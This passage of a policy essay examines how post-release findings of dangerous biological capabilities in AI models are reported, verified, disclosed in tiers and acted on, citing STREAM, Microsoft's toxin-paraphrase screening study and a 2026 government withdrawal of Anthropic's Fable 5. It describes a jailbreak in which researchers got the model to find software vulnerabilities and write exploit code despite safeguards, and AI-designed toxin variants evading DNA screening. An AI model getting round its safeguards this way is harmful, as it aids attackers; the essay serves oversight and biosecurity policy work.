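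Export controls are harder to deal with. They restrict the transfer of technical information that could help someone make weapons, and in the US they can apply even when someone shares it with a foreign colleague in the same building. Hersman warns that companies face civil or criminal penalties for sending controlled findings to the wrong person, so staying silent can seem safer than reporting them. A British virologist and an American developer might each need legal advice before exchanging detailed evidence.

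The developer can avoid much of the problem by describing what the model can do without including its dangerous answers. For example, reporting that the model correctly diagnosed 26 of 30 failed experiments with a harmless virus gives nobody a method for making a weapon. Specialists who needed to see dangerous answers would still need a lawful way to receive them, and Hersman thinks Congress may have to change the rules. Her centre would also have trouble including many of the people who build frontier models, because normally only US citizens could get the necessary clearances.

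### Whether agencies could use the reports

Kolt and colleagues argue that a government body receiving these reports must keep the information secure, understand it, have the authority and resources to respond, and act independently. CAISI has technical experience and can call on specialists from other agencies. But it reports informally to the White House, which raises doubts about its independence, and its voluntary agreements give it little power over a company that refuses to act.

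Governments could borrow people from AI companies, as Hersman suggests, or share the cost of employing them. This would bring in expertise quickly, but an employee on loan from one developer might be reluctant to criticise it or might learn about a competitor's problems. University virologists would have fewer conflicts of interest and know more about the biology, but would need help testing models.

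Waiting until an agency has all the necessary experts would also be a mistake, because agencies learn which skills they need partly by handling real cases. A small office could begin with the few findings that developers have already confirmed. In the invented case, the virologist has already discovered the model's skill. The office's staff would have her results, the company's repeat of her test and the safety report that both tests contradict, and they could ask two or three independent virologists whether the evidence was sound.

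## What a report should contain and who may read it

Independent virologists could judge the finding only if the report specified which model their colleague used, what she asked it and how she marked its answers. The developer has to find the version she tested, and a competitor wants to know whether its own model might have the same skill. Some of these details could also help an attacker, so not everyone should get the same report.

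### Ten fields and the decisions they serve

| Field | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Which system the developer should test again |
| Date and finder | Which records to preserve, whom to ask for more, and when any deadline began |
| Claim in the release assessment that the finding contradicts | Whether to reopen the assessment |
| Type of task | Which specialists should check the finding, and which users the ability could help |
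| Strength of evidence | Whether to act at once or test further |
| Reproducibility | How to repeat the test, and how long that will take |
| Safeguards active at the time | Whether to repair an existing safeguard or build a new one |
| Estimated exposure | How urgently to act, and how far back to search stored conversations |
| Other models likely to share the ability | Which other developers to warn |
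| Steps already taken | What to do next, and who already knows |

An outside finder can rarely complete every field. Users usually see a product's name but not the exact version behind it. If the virologist gives the product, her account and the time of each conversation, the developer can look up the version. She should write "unknown" where she would have to guess, and send the report without waiting to fill the gaps.

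The developer can also better estimate how often the model has given the kind of advice she found. Suppose people had 100 million conversations with the model in its first three months, and one in 100,000 asked for help with a failed virology experiment. About 1,000 conversations might then contain such advice. Nearly all would come from legitimate researchers, but specialists could read all 1,000 if the developer had kept them.

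A report should quote the contradicted claim exactly and give the date of the developer's safety report, because the developer may later revise that document. Identifying the claim also helps staff distinguish capability findings from the many complaints about alarming answers.

Of the four items on SB 53's form, only the date and the short description overlap with the table. The other two concern the law's definition of an incident and internal use of the model. A developer could complete the form without mentioning the model's version, its safeguards, the claim that proved wrong or how to repeat the result.

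California's SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more, a feature worth copying because it allows a first report to be short and early. The law also exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests. The virologist's finding doesn't qualify as a critical safety incident, so the exemption might not cover it. She would be wise to leave dangerous details out of any report to the state.

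### The STREAM standard

The most detailed published standard covers tests that developers describe when they release a model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- what danger the test relates to, and what result would show that the model has or lacks the ability;
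- how many questions the test contains, and who or what graded the answers;
- which version the testers used, with which safeguards, and how they drew out its abilities;
- the scores, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs;
- how people did on the same test, or why no human comparison was possible;
- what the developer concluded, what would prove it wrong, and who disagreed.

A test description earns one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets and none for the rest. The first version of the criteria applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, not to red-teaming or human trials. It grades the reporting, not the test, so a clear account of a poor test can score well. This limit is reasonable because readers need the account to tell that the test was poor.

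One sample answer in STREAM concerns the virologist's subject. In it, an imaginary developer records in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only minor evidence of that skill and would lead to more testing. If the developer in the invented case had written something like this, readers could have seen how much its word "unreliable" depended on a single test.

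Actual reports contained much less. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were met in full, and seven were met by none. Coverage of individual tests was less complete. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, while Google met no more than five of 19 for any test.

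Small omissions could mislead a reader. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question has one correct answer. On the version that SecureBio recommends, where a model must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Anyone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments. Google gave no human scores for its tests of Gemini. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

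All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were judging companies against their own standard, though they sent the companies their assessments for comment. The three reports they assessed came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. The figures are therefore a baseline, and later reports may have improved on it.

None of the three reports specified concretely what would show its conclusions to be wrong, and this is the gap that matters most after release. An outsider with contrary evidence then has to argue about what would count as disproof as well as about the evidence itself. Developers that follow the EU's code write down such conditions, but for the AI Office, not the public.

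A report made after release needs several things that STREAM leaves out, because the finder has usually discovered the ability by accident rather than in a planned test. The report should quote the disputed claim, estimate how many people have had access, and describe the safeguards in the live product, which may differ from those in the developer's tests. It should also name other models that may have the ability and list everyone who already knows about it.

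The report should also explain how the finder chose the examples. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, but a user who is impressed by a few good answers may forget the bad ones. The virologist picked her 30 experiments before she saw any of the model's diagnoses, and saying so makes her result much more convincing.

### When the evidence is itself dangerous

An information hazard is true information whose spread could enable harm. McCaslin and colleagues give three examples: detailed information on how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, detailed information on how to carry out critical steps of an attack, and little-known details about specific pathogens. Even a report with none of these can alert attackers to a weakness they had overlooked.

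The detail needed to verify a report may also be enough to misuse it. To confirm that a model gives expert help with a dangerous virus, a specialist needs the question, the complete answer and the reasons for thinking it correct, all of which an attacker would also want. The reasons may be the most useful part to an attacker, because they separate the model's good advice from its mistakes, which the attacker might not be able to do alone.

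The virologist avoided most of this problem by using a harmless virus. When no harmless substitute exists, the finder can remove the dangerous parts and leave enough to show how demanding the task was. STREAM contains an example in which black bars hide the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but the reader can still see that the hidden protocol had four steps and ran to about 600 words. The example also places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

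Readers of a redacted report have to take the missing details on trust. STREAM partly addresses this by letting a developer keep sensitive details out of a public report without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. A finder could do the same. She could also deposit a cryptographic hash of her evidence, which is a short code calculated from the file. The hash does not reveal the contents, but an altered file would no longer match it.

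### Who should see which details

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the results of biological tests into three tiers. The public tier includes the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. The second tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. It adds full descriptions of the feared attack, detailed methods and interpretation, and the techniques testers used to improve the model's performance. The private tier contains specific weaknesses, training data and unpublished datasets. This information goes only to those who need it to make a decision, such as the developer and sometimes national security agencies.

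STREAM asks developers to describe those techniques in the public report, because a score means little without them. But the Forum's tiers keep the details within trusted networks, although the Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted them public. For a capability finding, a sensible compromise is to publish the number of hours spent and the general approach, but keep the exact prompts private.

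The Forum's advice is harder to apply to a released model with an unexpected dangerous skill, because two of its recommendations then conflict. The Forum favours naming a model that is publicly available, since outside experts can then help to reduce the danger. But it advises against publishing which model a team tested if the results reveal an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

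Safety claims raise a similar tension. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, but it accepts that researchers may publish little beyond an overall risk level once a model crosses a threshold. A company following this advice could publish detailed evidence that its model was safe, then say almost nothing when that evidence turned out to be wrong. The guidance reflects the views of the Forum's member companies, which have commercial reasons to prefer this arrangement.

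It would be better to name the model publicly as soon as the developer has restricted the ability, or after a fixed period if it has not. The Forum suggests that knowledge of a weakness could be shared more widely after a fix or a set time, such as 12 months. Twelve months may be right for a working jailbreak, but it is too long to withhold the fact that a safety report was wrong, because developers now replace models within months and customers are relying on the report in the meantime.

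The virologist's finding could therefore exist in three versions:

1. The public version corrects the developer's claim. It gives the general kind of skill, the number of cases, the result and its limitations.
2. The version for other developers adds what they need to test their own models, including the form and length of the notes she supplied and a few of the harmless problems. It explains why the classifiers let her questions through.
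3. The version for cleared specialists contains the complete conversations, the grading notes and the results of any later test involving dangerous viruses. The specialists write a short statement for the other two versions on whether the evidence supports the claim.

All three versions should carry the same reference number. Otherwise, an official who receives two of them by different routes might take them for independent discoveries. Each shortened version should also explain what kind of material is missing and why. SB 53 requires developers to do this when they redact the safety documents they publish, and to keep the complete text for five years.

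### The protein-design disclosure

The Microsoft-led team behind the 2025 Science study of DNA-order screening has already used layered disclosure. In the autumn of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, used open-source design tools to "paraphrase" the toxin ricin, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* puts it. The tools produced thousands of sequences that differed from ricin's but were meant to keep the protein's shape, and possibly its function.

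The screening software works mainly by comparing orders with known hazards. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to test the new sequences, and thousands went undetected. Wittmann and his colleagues eventually published the work as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

The suppliers' leaders were among the first to know because they could act on the problem. The team also told a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. The Tech (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official, came to the workshop with the paper and advised against distributing it. The team then organised its work like a computer emergency response team, following the software industry's practice of coordinated disclosure.

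Jacob Beal of RTX BBN, which makes screening software, asked his colleagues whom they could safely tell about the experiment. They reasoned that they could include anyone who already had the tools and expertise to repeat it within a few hours. The same test is useful for capability findings, because keeping a finding secret achieves little against people who could quickly make it themselves.

In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said that all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. To check that the fix worked on more than ricin, the team expanded the study to 72 proteins (62 controlled toxins and 10 viral proteins). Some of the original programs had caught almost none of the variants that looked most likely to work, while others had done better. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the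 updated programs detected an average of 97% of those variants.

Nobody had made the altered proteins for the study, so "likely to work" was a computer's prediction, and the original danger may have been smaller than it looked. A later laboratory study of harmless proteins suggested that the design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and escapes the updated software. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then tried a harder form of evasion on four updated programs. Two handled it without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. The researchers expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

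The team kept the work confidential for ten months. In about July 2024, it told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA suppliers, about the work and gave them the details of the fix at the same time. It published a preprint in December 2024, with much of the sensitive information removed, and the Science paper in October 2025.

Science's reviewers had asked for some of the withheld details, so the team let a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), control access to them. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said the team considered whether releasing each kind of data would make harm any easier than it already was. They decided that much of the information would not, and put it back into the published paper. They divided the rest into three tiers: the altered sequences, the sequences together with a record of which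 ones the software had caught, and the computer code for the whole process. The second tier is more sensitive than the first because it shows which sequences the software missed, just as a graded set of a model's answers is more sensitive than an ungraded one because it shows which answers are correct.

Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms, while rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that the rules allow data to be declassified when the risk falls, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. As far as the company knows, this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered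 access to hazardous information.

Wittmann says that deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and two years, far longer than the repair. The next team could save much of that time by agreeing on access tiers in advance.

Microsoft's case concerned a set of freely available design tools rather than one released chatbot, and the team did not set out to disprove a developer's safety report. The DNA suppliers welcomed the warning and could protect themselves without any change to the tools. The virologist is contradicting a published claim by the company best able to fix the problem, so she has more reason than Microsoft's team did to give a copy of her report to someone independent.

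In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine to control mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even many vaccinated animals. They published their methods openly in the Journal of Virology, without any tiers of access. Mousepox does not make people ill, but critics feared that someone might try a similar change on a related human virus. Supporters replied that other scientists needed the warning. Delaying publication would not have led to a quick fix because the researchers, unlike Microsoft's team, had no software to update.

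### A specimen report

This is the virologist's first report to the developer, written before the company has repeated her test. The model's name and all the dates are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Model M, in the public chat product. Exact version unknown; a list of conversation times is attached. |
| Date and finder | 3 to 7 September, three months after release. The finder is a university virologist. |
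| Claim contradicted | The safety report of 1 June describes the model's advice on failed virology experiments as fluent but unreliable, and states that users need a specialist to correct it. |
| Type of task | Diagnosing failed laboratory experiments and suggesting remedies. All the experiments used a harmless virus. The finder supplied an expert's description of each, so the result may not apply to novices. |
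| Strength of evidence | The model gave the right cause and a workable remedy in 26 of 30 cases (87%, with a plausible range of about 70% to 95%). Two colleagues graded the answers independently and agreed. The finder chose the cases before seeing any answers. There was no comparison group. |
| Reproducibility | One fresh conversation for each case, with no repeats. The causes are unpublished. The finder can send the problems and solutions securely, and asks the developer to keep them out of training data. |
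| Safeguards active | Those of the ordinary public product. The model refused nothing, and the finder used no jailbreak. |
| Estimated exposure | Anyone has been able to use the model since 1 June. The finder does not know how many people have done so, and knows of no misuse or harm. |
| Other models | Not tested. The developer should first check its other products that use the same underlying model. |
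| Steps already taken | The finder has saved the conversations offline and told only the two graders. She has not tested the model on dangerous viruses. |

If the developer confirms the result and extends its safeguards, the public version could be much shorter:

> In September an outside virologist found that Model M diagnoses failed laboratory experiments more reliably than our safety report of 1 June stated. The model was right in 26 of 30 cases, all involving a harmless virus. We repeated the test and got the same result, then corrected the report and extended our safeguards. We know of no misuse. An independent institute has examined the evidence we are withholding and agrees that the evidence supports this account.

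The notice leaves out the problems, the answers and the form of the notes the virologist supplied. Customers can understand the correction without these details, which could show an attacker how to get equally good help from a model without the new safeguards.

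## How a reported finding is checked and acted on

When the virologist's report arrives, the developer has to judge how serious the finding is, find out whether it is true and decide what to change. These tasks overlap, because the developer can take simple precautions before testing is finished. A government may also step in, as the US government did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a reported weakness in their cybersecurity safeguards.

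### From report to decision

The times in this table are rough estimates for a well-documented finding about a harmless virus.

| Step | Who could do it | Plausible time |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement of severity | The developer's safety staff and a virologist on call | One or two days |
| Temporary measures | The developer | Hours or days |
| Independent repetition | A government institute or outside evaluator | One to two weeks |
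| Test of other models | The same evaluator, or each developer | One to two weeks, partly in parallel |
| Lasting decision | The developer's leadership, sometimes with a government | Four to six weeks |
| Notice to the finder | The developer or a coordinator | Receipt within two days, then each result as it comes |

Biology has no agreed severity scale, but Anthropic has drafted one for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff score how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort an attack would then need, and how easily someone could learn the technique. They may raise the resulting level but not lower it.

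The virologist's finding would score high because the model gave expert help with many different experiments and nobody would need to learn a technique to get that help.

Anthropic's scale measures an attacker's gain against whatever tools exist at the time, including other AI models, which would work badly in biology. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that uncovered it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same result today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for a flaw people know how to find and fix, but a dangerous skill in virology remains dangerous when a second model acquires it. A biological scale should therefore keep the fixed 2023 baseline that Anthropic uses for uplift and record separately which other models have the skill.

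To repeat the virologist's test, an evaluator could collect 20 unpublished failures from several laboratories, all involving harmless viruses, and set a pass mark, say 14 correct diagnoses, before seeing any answers. A model that is right half the time would pass by luck about 6% of the time, and a model with the 87% success rate the virologist measured would pass about 99% of the time. A model with a true rate of 70% would pass only about 61% of the time, so after a narrow fail the evaluator should test more cases before reaching a conclusion.

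The evaluator should test both the public product and a version that does not refuse requests. To learn whether the skill extends to dangerous viruses, cleared specialists could ask the model a few written questions about them and judge the answers without laboratory work.

Testing other models takes time because virologists have to grade the answers. Giving the 20 cases to eight models would produce 160 answers. If two virologists each spent 15 minutes on every answer, grading would take 80 hours of their combined time. If the tests show that all eight models have the skill, withdrawing one achieves little, but all eight developers have a problem to fix.

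Meanwhile, the developer should stop deleting relevant conversations. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for Fable 5. If the developer in the invented case had the same rule, it would already have deleted about two-thirds of the conversations since release by the time the virologist wrote, and it would delete more each day.

The lasting decision should include a corrected safety report and a date for reviewing any new restriction. The developer should tell the finder what it concluded and why, and when she may speak publicly. If the developer rejects her finding, she needs to know soon enough to take it to someone independent.

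### What the developer can change

The quickest response is usually to widen a classifier so that it catches requests for the newly discovered skill and sends them to a weaker model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked this way. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update on 7 August narrowed the block and reduced the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%, after staff had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. A developer can therefore impose a crude block within days but may need two months to make it precise, and a new jailbreak could still get past it.

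Trusted access lets some researchers keep using capabilities that the classifier blocks for everyone else. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives vetted professionals Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced the first participants, but at that point only US organisations could use the model. Vetting cannot exclude a qualified scientist who conceals a harmful purpose, or someone who steals a qualified scientist's account. Each company now decides for itself who gets advanced biological capabilities, so SecureBio wants a national standard that would withhold them from unverified users by default.

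Removing a tool or feature works when the danger depends on it. If a model can design hazardous sequences only when connected to a protein-design program, the developer can disconnect the program and leave the rest of the product unchanged. This would not help in the virologist's case, because the model needed only a good description of the experiment.

Returning users to an earlier model is simple if that model lacks the reported capability, so the developer should first test it on the 20 cases. Without this test, the developer may send people with dangerous questions to a model that answers them just as well and has weaker safeguards.

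Full withdrawal stops all use through the developer's own service, including legitimate uses. It makes sense when the developer cannot separate the dangerous skill from the rest of the model, or when its classifiers have failed and it has no quick replacement. Some users would switch to competitors' models, which is another reason to test those models early.

A warning to DNA-synthesis firms is most useful when the finding concerns sequences. According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the main US list used in screening has 63 regulated agents and toxins, and export rules bring the total to about 150. If a design tool turned out to produce dangerous sequences unlike any of these, the firms could update their software, as they did after Microsoft's warning. The virologist's finding would give them no new sequence to look for, though they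 might check unfamiliar customers more carefully.

Health agencies would have even less to act on. They could watch for unusual outbreaks, but they could not tell from a model's general skill in troubleshooting which disease to prepare for. A finding about a particular kind of pathogen would help them more, if they received it early. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, note that vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure all have long lead times.

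### When anyone can download the model

The developer of an open-weight model has almost none of these options, because people who have downloaded the weights can run their own copies offline and pass them on. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, write that weights cannot be "unreleased".

The developer can still ask hosting sites to stop new downloads, which slows the spread without affecting existing copies. Cloud companies that run the model for customers can add classifiers or stop offering it. These measures matter for the largest models because few people own the hardware to run them. The developer can also publish a safer version, though anyone with bad intentions will keep the old one. Any further protection has to come from people who can interrupt an attack at a later stage, such as DNA suppliers and disease-surveillance teams.

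Most of the protection has to come before release because so little can be done after a model is released. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers of the riskiest models to show that the danger is acceptably low before publishing the weights. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that evaluators should assume the built-in safeguards will fail.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

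The main precedent for government action on a finding made after release concerned hacking, not biology. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability it had found.

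Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. According to Fortune (2026), the White House learned of it on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call about something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon shared its report with officials that night, and that at least five other companies also called the administration.

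The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

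Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere. He wrote that the requirement would last "until further notice" and that disobeying it would carry criminal and civil penalties (The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). He also mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said he gave no specific details. US citizens could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched them off for everyone.

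Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports to foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement on one company by private letter, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal framework at least plausible on its face and noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

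The order's legal basis is weak because using a model may not count as exporting it. People send a question and receive an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The military-intelligence rule also covers only certain countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to foreigners from every country. One company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted it.

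Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that recalling models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

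The published technical evidence mostly supports Anthropic, although the company produced much of it. Anthropic later tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all eight could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that a group of cybersecurity executives and experts also urged the administration to lift the order, arguing that the order could help America's adversaries.

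Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 18 full days offline.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. Government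 testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards. The company also promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. The virologist's finding involves neither a jailbreak nor a pattern of misuse, so even this promise might not cover it.

### What carries over to biology

Communication as poor as June's would be at least as damaging in a biological case. A developer can't repair a weakness that officials refuse to describe, and can't easily dispute their judgement. Officials should send a written account of the finding with any demand, even if only cleared staff may read the full version.

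The problem of broad shutdowns would also apply to biological findings. Anthropic shut out hundreds of millions of people because it could not identify the ones covered by the order. Access could be partly restored on 26 June because officials could name the institutions they trusted. A developer that already verified its biology users could restrict one skill and leave most people unaffected, but governments would need fair rules for choosing those users. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing that month but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

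The episode may also discourage reporting. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that executives who find dangerous biological capabilities in their next model might hesitate to tell the administration. No law requires a company to report such a finding, and one that expects a 90-minute ultimatum in response has good reason not to.

Just Security notes that the Commerce Department can privately require a licence for activity it finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. That power would suit a biological danger better than the military-intelligence rule suited Amazon's jailbreak, but the government would still have to show that answering a question counts as an export.

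Other features of the case apply less well to the virologist's. Anthropic already knew that its model was exceptionally good at hacking, so the dispute was about safeguards. In the virologist's case, the developer was wrong about the capability itself, and a better classifier would not correct the safety report. Anthropic's strongest defence, that weaker models could do the same thing, would also be less reassuring in biology. When many models can find a software flaw, defenders benefit because the software's owner can fix it, but widespread skill in making pathogens does not lead to a comparable fix.

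The speed was also specific to cybersecurity, where someone can use a software exploit within minutes of obtaining it. A person with biological advice still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, so for most biological findings, a day spent consulting virologists would add little danger. But the eventual harm could be far greater than from a software exploit, because a pathogen can spread by itself and no company can release an update to stop it.

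### Acting on a false alarm or waiting for proof

Acting on every alarming report will repeatedly interrupt useful research, but waiting for proof may take too long. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, ran for eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis, and still produced an uncertain result.

A simple calculation shows why the right amount of evidence depends on the measure. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is real, *r* the extra chance of a catastrophe during the checking period if it is real and nobody acts, *H* the cost of that catastrophe and *C* the cost of a measure that would prevent it. On these terms the measure is worthwhile if:

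p × r × H > C

Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being real and, if it is real, two weeks of inaction would add a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from waiting is then $5 million. A wider classifier that took up 20,000 hours of researchers' time, valued at $50 an hour, would cost $1 million, so the developer should use it. A full withdrawal costing $200 million would not be justified. But if the added chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would rise to $500 million, and withdrawal would be justified too.

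Nobody can estimate *r* that precisely, so the formula cannot settle a real case. It supports taking precautions that are reversible and cause little disruption based on a credible first report, and demanding better evidence before a withdrawal. It also shows why temporary measures need an end date. If the classifier stayed in place for a year and researchers kept losing the same number of hours each week, they would lose 520,000 hours in total.

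A classifier that blocked everything resembling work on pathogens or toxins would obstruct vaccine and drug research. Scientists who make live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

Restricting access to a model's biology abilities holds back more useful research as models improve. Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the proteins worked, compared with a usual rate of 10–15%. Yet Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, sends life-science research questions to weaker models. Anthropic considers this restriction justified despite the lost research, but it doesn't publish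 an estimate of how much is lost, so outsiders cannot check that judgment.

### How ready the US government is

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined how the federal government would handle three hypothetical AI emergencies. In the biological one, a company's scientists worry that future techniques could defeat the safeguards on an open-weight model, but executives release it anyway. Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and the model makes biological weapons easier to develop.

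The researchers divided preparedness into detecting a threat, passing the warning to senior officials and responding, and they found gaps in all three. The executive order then in force required developers to report the results of safety tests, but not a worrying capability that staff noticed in some other way. An official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not understand why it mattered. The government had also done little to plan its response. The analysis used written scenarios, so it can identify apparent weaknesses in the system but can't show how officials would behave under pressure.

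In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak within two days of the release, but the warning reached the White House by chance, and officials improvised their response. Hersman, who proposes the AI Threat Fusion Center, calls this a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along.

The government has since done more for cybersecurity than for biology. The June executive order set up a clearing house for software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has agreed to take part. Hersman's centre is meant to serve the equivalent purpose in biology. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that neither the government nor outside evaluators can yet test models at scale before release, and they want CAISI to hire more people and prepare tests for open models. CSIS warned earlier that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened CAISI and its parent agency.

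Wasil and colleagues recommended a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, a dedicated preparedness office, written plans with clear triggers, and regular drills.

One of those drills could begin with the virologist's report arriving when no attack is under way. Officials would have to find a virologist with a security clearance, obtain a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and decide whether to warn other developers before testing was complete. They would also have to agree in advance on what evidence would justify imposing or lifting a restriction.
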